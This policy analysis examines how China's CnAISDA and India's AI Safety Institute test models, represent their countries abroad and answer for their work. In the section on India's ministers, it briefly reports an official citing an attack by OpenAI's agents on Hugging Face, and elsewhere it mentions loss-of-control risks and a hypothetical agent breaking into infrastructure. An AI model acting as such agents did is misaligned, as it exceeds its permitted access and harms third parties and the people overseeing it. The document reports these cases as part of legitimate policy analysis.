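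American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise, which the network presented in San Francisco in November 2024. They tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and a tendency to invent facts not in a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, even for the same model.

Singapore led the second exercise, which included Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants tested two open models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers, and their judgments sometimes differed. The participants concluded that they needed clearer instructions for the human reviewers and translations that fitted each culture. China and India did not take part, although the languages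 included Mandarin and Telugu, a language that tens of millions of Indians speak.

The group divided the third exercise, on AI agents, by subject. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and concentrated on problems of method, because agent testing was still new.

These exercises are strong evidence that models can be tested without a single agency. They also suggest how CnAISDA could do so. Its members could put the Shanghai laboratory in charge of one subject and CAICT in charge of another, then have a second member repeat part of each test. The leadership would last only as long as the exercise, so no member would have to accept another as its permanent superior.

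But the institutes had chosen to take part, and most could draw on dedicated AI safety staff. The first two exercises used open models, so no developer had to grant access. The participants could also spend months comparing methods without having to advise a government before a launch. CnAISDA could probably do similar research now if its members wanted to. India could do so once its hub had a few working cells. Urgent tests of closed models would still need a developer's consent and somebody to assign the work.

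## Can the two bodies speak for their countries abroad?

CnAISDA can bring Chinese experts and foreign officials together, but a vice premier led the Chinese side when China opened formal AI talks with the United States in September 2026. India's institute does not yet speak in its own name, so ministers and ministry officials speak for India on AI safety.

### Attendance, recognition, position and commitment

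Speaking for a country can mean four different things:

- attendance, when somebody from the body takes part in an international meeting;
- recognition, when a foreign government or institute treats the body as its counterpart;
- stating a position, when the body sets out its country's view with its government's authority;
- commitment, when the body makes a promise that its government then has to keep.

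A body can have access to international meetings, recognition from other institutes, or authority to make promises for its state without having the other two. DigiChina reports that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings in San Francisco in November 2024, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first convened. China was not a member and had no institute for other members to recognise. A state can also make promises without an institute, as China did when it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

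Only a body's own government can authorise it to state a position or make a promise for its country. CnAISDA may win recognition abroad by being useful to foreign institutes, but it cannot gain that authority from them.

| Level | CnAISDA | IndiaAI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Hosts events in Paris and Shanghai | No known attendance in its own name |
| Recognition | Foreign delegates come to its events; no known formal agreement with another institute | Foreign surveys list it, but it has no known director or staff to meet |
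| National position | Claims to represent China; the extent of its authority is unclear | Ministers and officials state India's position |
| Commitment | No known case; China's leaders and ministers do this | No known case; the government would do this |

### What CnAISDA proposed in Paris

At its launch in February 2025, Xue Lan presented the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, "representing the Chinese side" in dealings with other countries' institutes, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. An official list of the Paris summit's side events also described it as the Chinese equivalent. This is weak evidence that France recognised it, because the summit's organisers may have copied the description from the side event's hosts.

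More than 150 people registered at the launch venue. The guests came from universities such as Oxford and Berkeley, think tanks such as Brookings, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The organisers' account lists no foreign officials or AI safety institutes among them, so it is unclear whether the launch drew a diplomatic audience as well as an expert one.

At the event, CnAISDA shared an initiative on international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. It has six points:

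1. The United Nations should be the central platform for consultations on AI governance, while AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice.
2. Countries should work together against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.
3. Scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and set early warning thresholds for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.
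4. Research institutions, companies and governments should share more information about safety standards, regulation and research.
5. Governments should support international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess risks.
6. Leading AI countries should help others to build their capacity, including platforms for safety testing.

An early warning threshold is a measurable level of risk at which somebody has to act before a system becomes dangerous. For example, governments might agree to require extra safeguards once a model can guide an untrained person through a specific step in making a biological weapon. The initiative sets no such thresholds and does not say who would measure the risk, whom the testers would have to warn or what would happen next. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines supply some of this detail, but they are one laboratory's judgement, not an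 international agreement.

The Chinese version is vaguer on this point. It calls for early warnings about systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks, but does not mention "thresholds". Unlike a threshold, which requires an agreed measurement, a warning can rest on a scientist's judgement, so people who read only the English might think the association had proposed something more exact. The translators may not have intended the difference. Elsewhere the Chinese is more specific, calling for an expert group on testing and evaluation where the English mentions only "assessment".

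CnAISDA's most ambitious idea, in the first point, was that the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This is difficult to reconcile with open-weight models, a Chinese speciality, because nobody can recall them after release. Fu Ying defended such models in a newspaper article the same week. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. That is a reason to prefer open models in general, but it doesn't show how anyone would stop a dangerous one from spreading.

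The initiative follows official policy closely. The United Nations is China's preferred venue for such discussions, and Xue said the association was helping to implement the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. But CnAISDA "calls on governments" to improve AI safety, as an outside group would, rather than making a promise on the state's behalf. Well-connected experts wrote the initiative with official support, so it probably comes close to a Chinese national position, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

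### From open panels to a closed-door dialogue

CnAISDA was more prominent at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 than it had been in Paris. AI Frontiers reported that it hosted several well-attended panels with foreign experts. The panels covered technical verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping an agreement, and the risks that AI agents pose to whole systems. Many in the audience were probably hearing about these subjects for the first time. CnAISDA could also speak with more authority than in Paris because an official had since confirmed the government's support.

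On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure at the same annual conference. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance counted more than 70 participants. They included science and technology officials from foreign embassies and members of the conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Diplomats attended, which was an advance on Paris, but their attendance does not necessarily mean that they regard CnAISDA as a counterpart institute.

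Andrew Yao opened the meeting by describing his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation. He named three risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means the weakening of people's own thinking. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, also from Tsinghua, spoke about benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. Such models usually grade an organisation by how well developed its procedures are.

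Participants then discussed evaluation methods, the role of AI safety institutes and the mutual recognition of standards. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test or certificate instead of testing again. This would help developers that sell in several countries, but governments would have to trust one another's testers. CnAISDA could not grant recognition on China's behalf without official authority.

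The organisers reported no agreement, joint test or date for another meeting. They also gave no details about critical infrastructure, though the title mentioned it. Participants may have reached private understandings, since closed meetings let people speak freely. The public result was a promise that CnAISDA, "representing China", would strengthen its exchanges with foreign institutes.

CnAISDA's leading members have continued their diplomacy through other institutions. In the week of 4 December 2026, Xue moderated a forum in Hong Kong organised by Tsinghua, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, does not mention CnAISDA. Chinese experts there rejected calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow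 AI development, but favoured cooperation with the United States on safety. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

Xue could presumably have held the same discussion without CnAISDA. The association's name is most useful to a foreign institute that doesn't know which of the many Chinese experts and laboratories to approach, and much less useful to people who can already contact Xue directly.

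### A vice premier for the talks with Washington

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of the eighth round of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the meeting.

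Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at their Washington summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which broadly matches the White House's. A Chinese spokesperson later called the arrangement "inter-governmental", according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

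None of these accounts describes CnAISDA as taking part in the talks. Its members may have advised the delegation, and Xue already advises China's cabinet, but advisers do not represent the state. He Lifeng was well placed to negotiate because he already led the trade talks with Bessent and could connect AI to other issues between the two governments, such as tariffs.

The choice does not show that China's distributed design had failed, because the United States has a single government centre for testing AI and still sent its treasury secretary to lead. An AI safety institute of any design is unlikely to lead negotiations between rival powers, although its experts might do much of the preparation.

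Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much narrower category. A written text might have settled which he meant, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The scope of even a commitment between heads of state can therefore be unclear.

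The US and China confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the round took place as planned, or who would have spoken for China.

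People close to the Chinese negotiators described a more detailed agenda to a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, they named three subjects:

- which situations count as major risks, and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control;
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not;
- how to give more countries a voice.

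CnAISDA's members could help with the definitions, since the Shanghai laboratory has already drawn its own red lines. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss another technical subject, what developers must do before releasing a system. Chinese negotiators would need people who know how pre-release tests work, and CnAISDA could supply an existing group of them.

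CnAISDA is less suited to the incident channel. If an AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure at night, American officials would need to reach someone who could find out what had happened and speak for the government within hours. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked how the governments would define an incident and "who sits at each end". As an association with no known staff of its own, CnAISDA could hardly fill that role. China's national computer emergency response centre looks like a better candidate, with CnAISDA's laboratories on call to examine the model.

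### Would a new world organisation replace it?

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China supported creating a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Two months later, Geopolitechs predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance and represent "China and its allies" abroad, including at the United Nations, while the Cyberspace Administration would keep its domestic rules.

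CnAISDA's July 2026 dialogue counts against a simple version of this prediction, because ten months after the forecast the association was still holding meetings, receiving foreign delegates and claiming to represent China. But one well-attended evening is modest evidence of influence, and a government can let an old body continue long after moving the important business elsewhere.

The two bodies also have different purposes. An international organisation must act for all its members, so China could gather support there but could not use it as its own counterpart to the British institute. A foreign laboratory that wanted to compare test results with the Shanghai AI Laboratory would still need a Chinese partner. The new organisation is also part of a diplomatic programme that, according to AI Frontiers, increasingly focuses on spreading AI around the world, with catastrophic risk secondary.

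Xi has promoted this programme himself. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he offered to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, at its summit in New Delhi. When he states China's position in person, neither CnAISDA nor a new international secretariat is the country's main voice.

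Geopolitechs was probably right to doubt that CnAISDA would lead China's AI diplomacy. He Lifeng led the talks with the United States through existing trade channels. CnAISDA kept the work that ministers have little time for, such as expert discussions about tests and standards.

### Outside the network of institutes

The obvious place for such discussions is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, several governments committed to building it. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which omits the word "safety" and better describes the joint testing.

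Observers who spoke to DigiChina wondered whether China was absent because bureaucratic friction had delayed a Chinese institute, or because the organisers had wanted only "like-minded" partners. CnAISDA's creation gave the network a Chinese body to invite but did not remove the political obstacle. In its July 2026 announcement, CnAISDA listed its international ambitions but did not mention membership of the network, which it would have had good reason to advertise.

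India was not an initial member either. Its lack of an institute cannot fully explain this, because France joined more than two months before it launched INESIA. Indian officials could likewise have sought a place while still deciding what to build.

The United States was the network's first chair and promised it $11 million, but $3.8 million was to pass through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely dismantled. Singer and colleagues thought that American uncertainty might leave room for China to lead some international work with willing partners. They also warned that American policymakers feared technical cooperation could improve China's dangerous capabilities. The fear is reasonable in some fields, because a good test of whether a model can find software weaknesses may also help someone train a model to hack better.

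American partners face a more specific problem with BAAI, which the US government put on its Entity List in March 2025. The government generally justifies adding organisations to this trade blacklist by citing their links to foreign military activity. According to AI Frontiers, the listing prohibits organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. Conversation remains legal, but it is unclear when discussing how to test an AI model would count as transferring technology. A cautious university lawyer might advise an American researcher to avoid BAAI altogether.

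A coordinating network is both more exposed to such a listing and better able to work around it. One blacklisted member can make foreigners wary of the whole association, since anything they share with CnAISDA might reach BAAI. But each member keeps its own identity, so an American group could work directly with Tsinghua on a project without BAAI. If China had made BAAI its single national institute, the listing would have applied to its only formal counterpart to foreign institutes.

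Other countries have more freedom. Singapore's work with BAAI on red-teaming shows that a member of the international network can do technical work with a Chinese laboratory without CnAISDA arranging it. Britain's institute visited Beijing-AISI in 2024, and a small joint test of an open Chinese model would be a natural next step.

### India's ministers do the talking

India's representative on AI safety is easier to identify because it is the government. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke about the institute in an interview around that time. Hosting the summit put India at the centre of the international discussion for a week, though no working institute contributed.

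Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior minister for external affairs, stated India's position at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created the forum for all member states. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he called for human oversight, respect for human rights and measures to prevent misuse. He also argued that the United Nations was the right place for the discussion.

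Singh's speech had the authority that CnAISDA's Paris initiative lacked, but it was less specific. Singh supported human oversight and preventing misuse, which few governments would oppose, but proposed nothing as definite as early warning thresholds for catastrophic risk. He did insist that Global South countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take part meaningfully.

On 7 October, at an industry conference in New Delhi, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that the United States and China should not make safety rules without India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and other countries. Ayush reports that Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation. His remarks were a public appeal to a domestic audience and not necessarily a formal diplomatic request.

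Shrivastava may also have expected too much of the talks between the United States and China, which had agreed to exchange views and report incidents but not to write rules for the world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Exclusion could still hurt India, because it might hear late about a dangerous incident that the other two had already discussed.

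The Chinese negotiators are interested in giving more countries a voice, which may give India an opening. But a wider discussion could slow down a channel designed for emergencies. As a reasonable compromise, the two powers could notify each other at once and share their findings with other governments soon afterwards. India would then need an office that could receive a technical warning, assess it and tell the right ministries what to do.

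The IndiaAI Safety Institute could become that office, since a known ministry backs it. MeitY is looking for a director whose duties will include representing the institute. Until someone takes the post, Indian experts can still attend meetings. Members of an Indian delegation attended CnAISDA's dialogue in Shanghai, but no public account identifies any of them as coming from the institute.

### Does a voice need test results?

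In an October article in the Hindustan Times, Chaudhuri warns that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". His case depends on the idea that influence comes from doing the technical work. A delegate who has tested a model can name a failure, show how often it occurs and invite others to repeat the experiment, instead of only being able to support or oppose what others have found.

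Yao made the related argument at CnAISDA's dialogue in Shanghai that trust comes from open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. The best example is Singapore, which has a much smaller domestic market than India but led the international network's multilingual exercise and part of the one on agents. That gave it direct influence over which languages, tasks and methods the participants used.

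Governments also listen to countries that have many customers, important companies or the ability to convene others. India is the world's most populous country, and developers want its users. If its Parliament made safety tests a condition of launching a model there, foreign companies would have to take India's concerns seriously even if no Indian scientist had published a well-known benchmark. The New Delhi summit showed that other governments will come when India invites them.

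China's experience also supports the reply. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published far more detailed test results than any Indian body, but these results did not give CnAISDA a visible part in the talks with Washington. The United States negotiated with China because China is a rival power with advanced AI companies, and it would probably have done so even if no Chinese laboratory had published an evaluation.

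But a government with leverage from a large market still has to work out what to ask for. If an Indian minister tells a developer that its chatbot is unsafe, the developer can respond with its own test results, and the minister will need somebody who can check them. Similarly, a summit host can put a subject on the agenda but still needs evidence to persuade other governments to adopt a particular standard. India's market size and its ability to host summits can get it into negotiations, but test results would matter more once the discussion turned to details.

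India could start with its languages, where it has an advantage. An Indian team could test the safeguards of open models in Telugu, Tamil and mixed Hindi and English. It would not need access to unreleased systems or a place in the American and Chinese talks. The results would help foreign developers and institutes, many of which have few people who can judge answers in those languages.

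## Who answers for the work?

CnAISDA has well-known experts but no publicly known officers. India's institute has a job description for a director but no known director. It is therefore hard to tell who in either country would have to explain a failed test, an ignored warning or a decision not to test.

### What it takes to be accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court or an auditor.

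An institute that publishes an annual report but takes no questions is transparent but not accountable in this sense. Consequences can be mild, such as bad publicity or a smaller budget, but an institute that doesn't risk any is only volunteering information.

Public bodies often answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A laboratory might satisfy the academics who review its papers but disappoint a ministry that needed an answer in a week.

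Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, described a matching difficulty on the actor's side in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands." AI testing is very prone to it. One person chooses the tasks, another decides how many attempts the model gets, and others run the test, write the summary and approve its release. The report can be badly wrong even if each person's work is defensible.

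Thompson considered two common answers and found neither satisfactory as a general approach. The hierarchical answer is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of command, even if that person could not have known about the mistake. This lets off subordinates who used their own judgement. The collective answer is to blame the whole group, including members who objected or had no part in the decision.

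He preferred personal responsibility, under which officials are responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, by acting or failing to act, unless they did so in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. Several people can be responsible for the same outcome, and "somebody else would have done it" is a poor excuse. This approach requires good records, because a forum can't judge each person's part without knowing who decided what.

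### Experts without offices

Before the Paris launch, DigiChina found that CnAISDA's website listed ten "experts" but did not describe their roles or name a director. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described several people on the site as leaders, including Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, but identified them by their jobs at other institutions. "Leaders" may fairly describe their influence, but it does not show that any of them holds a post in the association.

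An office-holder has defined duties and can lose the post for neglecting them, whereas an expert's influence comes from knowledge and reputation. Xue Lan chaired CnAISDA's launch meeting and Fu Ying has been its main public spokesperson, but neither has a known position in the association that they could lose if it failed at something important.

In its announcement of the July 2026 dialogue in Shanghai, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance also did not identify who runs the association. It identified every speaker by his post at a member institution and named the announcement's writer and two reviewers.

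The association has no publicly known board, charter, annual report or secretariat, though Singer and colleagues thought the leading Tsinghua figures might join a secretariat if somebody created one. An unpublished charter may exist, but it would do little to help a foreign institute find out who was responsible for acting.

Other Chinese bodies do name their officers. When the China Cyberspace Security Association set up a committee on AI, it elected Lu Wei, deputy head of the national internet emergency response centre, as chairman. According to ijiwei's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, the committee also has a secretary-general and two vice chairmen, Huang Tiejun of BAAI and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both institutions belong to CnAISDA. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, launched in Shanghai in 2025, has an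 executive director, according to the editor's note to Chen (2026), *AI for good, co-creating the future*. Even the Tsinghua institute that helped launch CnAISDA has web pages for its leadership and annual reports, on a site run by the university.

Because the cybersecurity association's committee has a chairman, a body seeking answers has somebody to summon. The title does not make the chairman accountable, and the chairman may never have to face a hard question in public. CnAISDA's members are used to having such officers, so CnAISDA's lack of them is more likely the result of a choice or an unsettled dispute than of habit.

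### Can separate duties replace a common one?

A defender of the network could reply that its members already answer to somebody. The industry ministry can question CAICT and CCID. Universities have their own chain of command, and according to Singer and colleagues, their presidents are generally Communist Party officials. This supervision can be severe, since the state can remove the head of a laboratory without a parliamentary hearing.

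These separate duties are probably enough to establish who is responsible for work that one member does under its own name. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports list the lab and the researchers by name, so anyone who finds a mistake knows whom to tell.

The members' own lines of accountability work much less well for decisions that no single member is responsible for. Suppose a developer offers CnAISDA early access to a model and every laboratory assumes another will test it. No member has neglected a duty, because nobody assigned the job. The industry ministry can ask CAICT why it did nothing, but it has no evident authority over Tsinghua. Tsinghua can question its own professors but can hardly hold them responsible for a laboratory in Shanghai. China's cabinet could presumably investigate them all, but it would have to work out for itself who had promised what.

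The members' supervisors also want different things. A university may reward original papers, and a ministry may want its think tank to support industrial policy. A member could satisfy its supervisors for years without anyone asking whether the network had missed a dangerous model.

This gap does limited damage for now because CnAISDA has published no evaluation of its own. It would matter much more if its members began testing models together.

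### A director's job in search of a director

In May 2026, India advertised for somebody to lead its institute, with applications due by 2 June. The notice, IndiaAI's *Director*, offers a contract post in New Delhi, from which IndiaAI could transfer the holder to its other project locations. The director would:

- finalise the institute's scope of work;
- set up and manage the partnerships with universities, companies, civil society and ministries;
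- oversee the design and execution of evaluations and red-teaming;
- recruit researchers, engineers and policy specialists;
- represent the institute in India and abroad;
- monitor progress against approved milestones and take problems to the "competent authority".

On paper, this gives the institute a single person who oversees the tests and speaks for the whole institute, which CnAISDA lacks. A forum would know whom to call first. But a forum can't judge whether the institute did its job without knowing what the job was, and the scope of work was still unfinished 16 months after the government announced the institute. The director would help write that scope, so someone else should have to approve it.

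In Indian administration, "competent authority" is a stock phrase for whoever has the power to decide. IndiaAI does not identify this authority and in one place allows for more than one. The most likely candidates are the mission's chief executive and a senior official at MeitY. The director would also send reports to unnamed "senior leadership and oversight bodies". The listed duties do not include publishing test results or giving evidence to Parliament.

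There is no public sign that anyone had been appointed by late November 2026. MeitY could have chosen somebody without announcing it, but secrecy would be odd for a job that includes representing the institute abroad.

In September, IndiaAI advertised a second post, a contract manager for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. According to IndiaAI's notice, *General Manager*, this person would support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its institutional design. The institute evidently still needed help with its basic design when applications closed on 21 September, almost 16 weeks after the deadline for the director's job.

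The two jobs overlap. The manager would "lead" the evaluation of AI models and the director would "oversee" it. Both would manage partnerships and deal with foreign counterparts. The overlap would be harmless if the manager worked for the director, but IndiaAI wants the manager to report to the mission's leadership. Each could reasonably assume that the other had checked a doubtful test, so even a hub with only two senior posts could have a small problem of many hands.

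The mission's leadership changed at about the same time. Saurabh Vijay had taken charge as chief executive by 5 June, three days after the director's deadline, according to webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO* reported that the post had been vacant since Abhishek Singh left MeitY. Vijay holds it in addition to running the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues the Aadhaar identity numbers held by more than a billion people. The mission's new chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, is also a joint secretary at MeitY.

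Senior officials with two jobs may be good at getting decisions out of the government, but they have less time to supervise a new institute. Vijay used to head expenditure in Maharashtra's finance department, so he is well placed to check how money was spent, but he would probably need outside advice to judge the quality of a red-teaming exercise.

The change of chief also shows why Thompson wanted to hold people responsible and not just offices. Vijay can answer for what the mission has done since June 2026. Parliament would learn more about why the 2025 call for partners had produced no announced partners from the officials in charge at the time.

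### Who could question the director?

In India, members of Parliament can question the minister, who is politically responsible for MeitY and everything under it. But they may learn little from a written answer, as Jitin Prasada's evasive reply about the institute showed in 2024. A parliamentary committee could learn more because it can take evidence from officials and ask follow-up questions.

The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's public auditor, can examine how the ministry spends the mission's money and whether the spending achieves its purpose. Its reports go to Parliament. Auditors could find that the hub had funded a cell that tested nothing. But they would have more trouble deciding whether a completed test was sound, and they may overlook the safety pillar because its budget is small.

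The government's new Technology and Policy Expert Committee has members who could judge the science. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists B. Ravindran of IIT Madras, IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona, and representatives of industry bodies such as Nasscom. But the secretary of the IT ministry heads the committee, so the ministry would in effect be reviewing its own institute. The academic and industry members would also need to stand aside in some cases, because the IITs are likely candidates to become partners and the industry bodies represent companies whose products the institute might test. The committee also has no known duty to supervise the institute.

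These forums can question the ministry about the delay, but they can do little else until the institute has a director and working partners, because nobody else could explain an evaluation.

### One bad test under two designs

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory tests a new model and reports that it is not capable of a serious cyberattack. The developer then offers the model as an online service. Five months later, criminals use it to shut down computers at several hospitals, and patients die. Investigators find that the laboratory gave the model too few attempts at each task.

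The criminals carry most of the blame, and the developer should have done its own tests. But the laboratory's report had reassured people who might otherwise have taken precautions. The table is based on the assumption that India's institute has a director and working cells.

| Question | A member of CnAISDA | A partner of India's hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain? | The researchers and the head of their institution; nobody known for the association | The cell's leader, the director and, in Parliament, the minister |
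| To whom? | The university and the state bodies above it | The university, the hub, the mission's leadership and Parliament |
| Who can be removed? | The researchers and the institution's head; no known association officer | The partner, the cell's leader and the director |

In China, the laboratory's superiors could punish those responsible quickly and harshly, but it is much less certain that anyone outside the state would hear an explanation. Foreign institutes that had relied on the report could call CnAISDA at Tsinghua, but nobody there is known to have a duty to reply. Other CnAISDA members might want to expel the laboratory, though there are no public rules for doing so.

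The problem becomes harder if three members share the work. One designs the test, another runs it, and the third compares the results with those of other models. Each member could truthfully tell its superiors that it followed the plan, even if the plan was too weak. The association has no known officer responsible for catching that weakness.

India's hub could stop the cell's grant, and the university could discipline its leader. If the cell had asked for more time and the director had refused, the director would have to explain the refusal, and the cell would have to explain why it published anyway. If the cell had hidden the shortage of attempts, the director would be much less to blame, unless an ordinary check would have revealed it. A purely hierarchical approach would mean dismissing the director in either case, which might satisfy the public without fixing the test.

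Investigators would also need records from the developer. In November 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published guidelines under which companies should keep usage logs from their AI systems for 180 days. In the invented case, those logs would still exist after five months, but the company could have deleted them after seven. According to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*, the guidelines legally bind only auditors on CERT-In's approved list, not the companies that build AI. A cell would therefore have to follow them only if its host was one of those auditors.

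Legal liability is another open question. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reported that the government's promised consultation paper would cover AI safety, cybersecurity and algorithmic harm. If a later law makes safety tests compulsory, it should also settle when a tester is liable for a mistake. A university might refuse to host a cell if an honest error could lead to a ruinous lawsuit, but if testers had complete immunity, the hospitals would have no claim against a careless one.

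In November 2026, the Indian chain would have been much shorter than in the table. Because no partner or director was known, the minister would probably have had to explain why no public body had tested the model. He could have accurately said that the institute was not yet formally constituted, 22 months after he announced it, but that would have raised the question of who was responsible for the delay.

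### Does a named head invite political control?

One objection to appointing a single head is that a government can choose somebody compliant, threaten to end the director's contract, or replace a director who publishes an awkward finding. A network is harder to control because a minister would have to influence several institutions, each with its own reputation to protect.

A single head can also leave suddenly. The founding director of the American institute resigned shortly after the presidency changed in January 2025, as Singer and colleagues noted. In July 2026, Chris Fall resigned as director of its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after three months. Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* that Arvind Raman would take over. Neither resignation proves political interference, but foreign partners cannot rely much on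 a director's personal promises if directors change so often.

The objection is serious in India because the IndiaAI Mission supports the development of Indian AI models as well as the institute. The director might have to report that a model financed by the same mission was unsafe. The director's contract could end soon afterwards, or IndiaAI could move the director away from New Delhi. The advertised terms don't appear to protect against either.

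But unnamed leaders are no more independent than named ones. All of CnAISDA's members have ties to the state, and an official who disliked a result could pressure the head of a laboratory through the ordinary chain of command. Outsiders might never learn of it. When a government removes a named director, journalists can report it, ask why, and put the same questions to the successor.

The danger of political control is therefore a reason to protect the head better rather than to have no head. India could appoint its director for a fixed term, allow dismissal only for published reasons and guarantee the right to publish results without MeitY's approval. The director would also need someone outside the ministry to report interference to.

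As a more modest first step, CnAISDA's members could take turns chairing the association for a year and publish a list of who was responsible for each part of any joint test. The chair would still depend on the Chinese state, but foreign institutes would know whom to ask when a test went wrong, and the members would know who was supposed to investigate.
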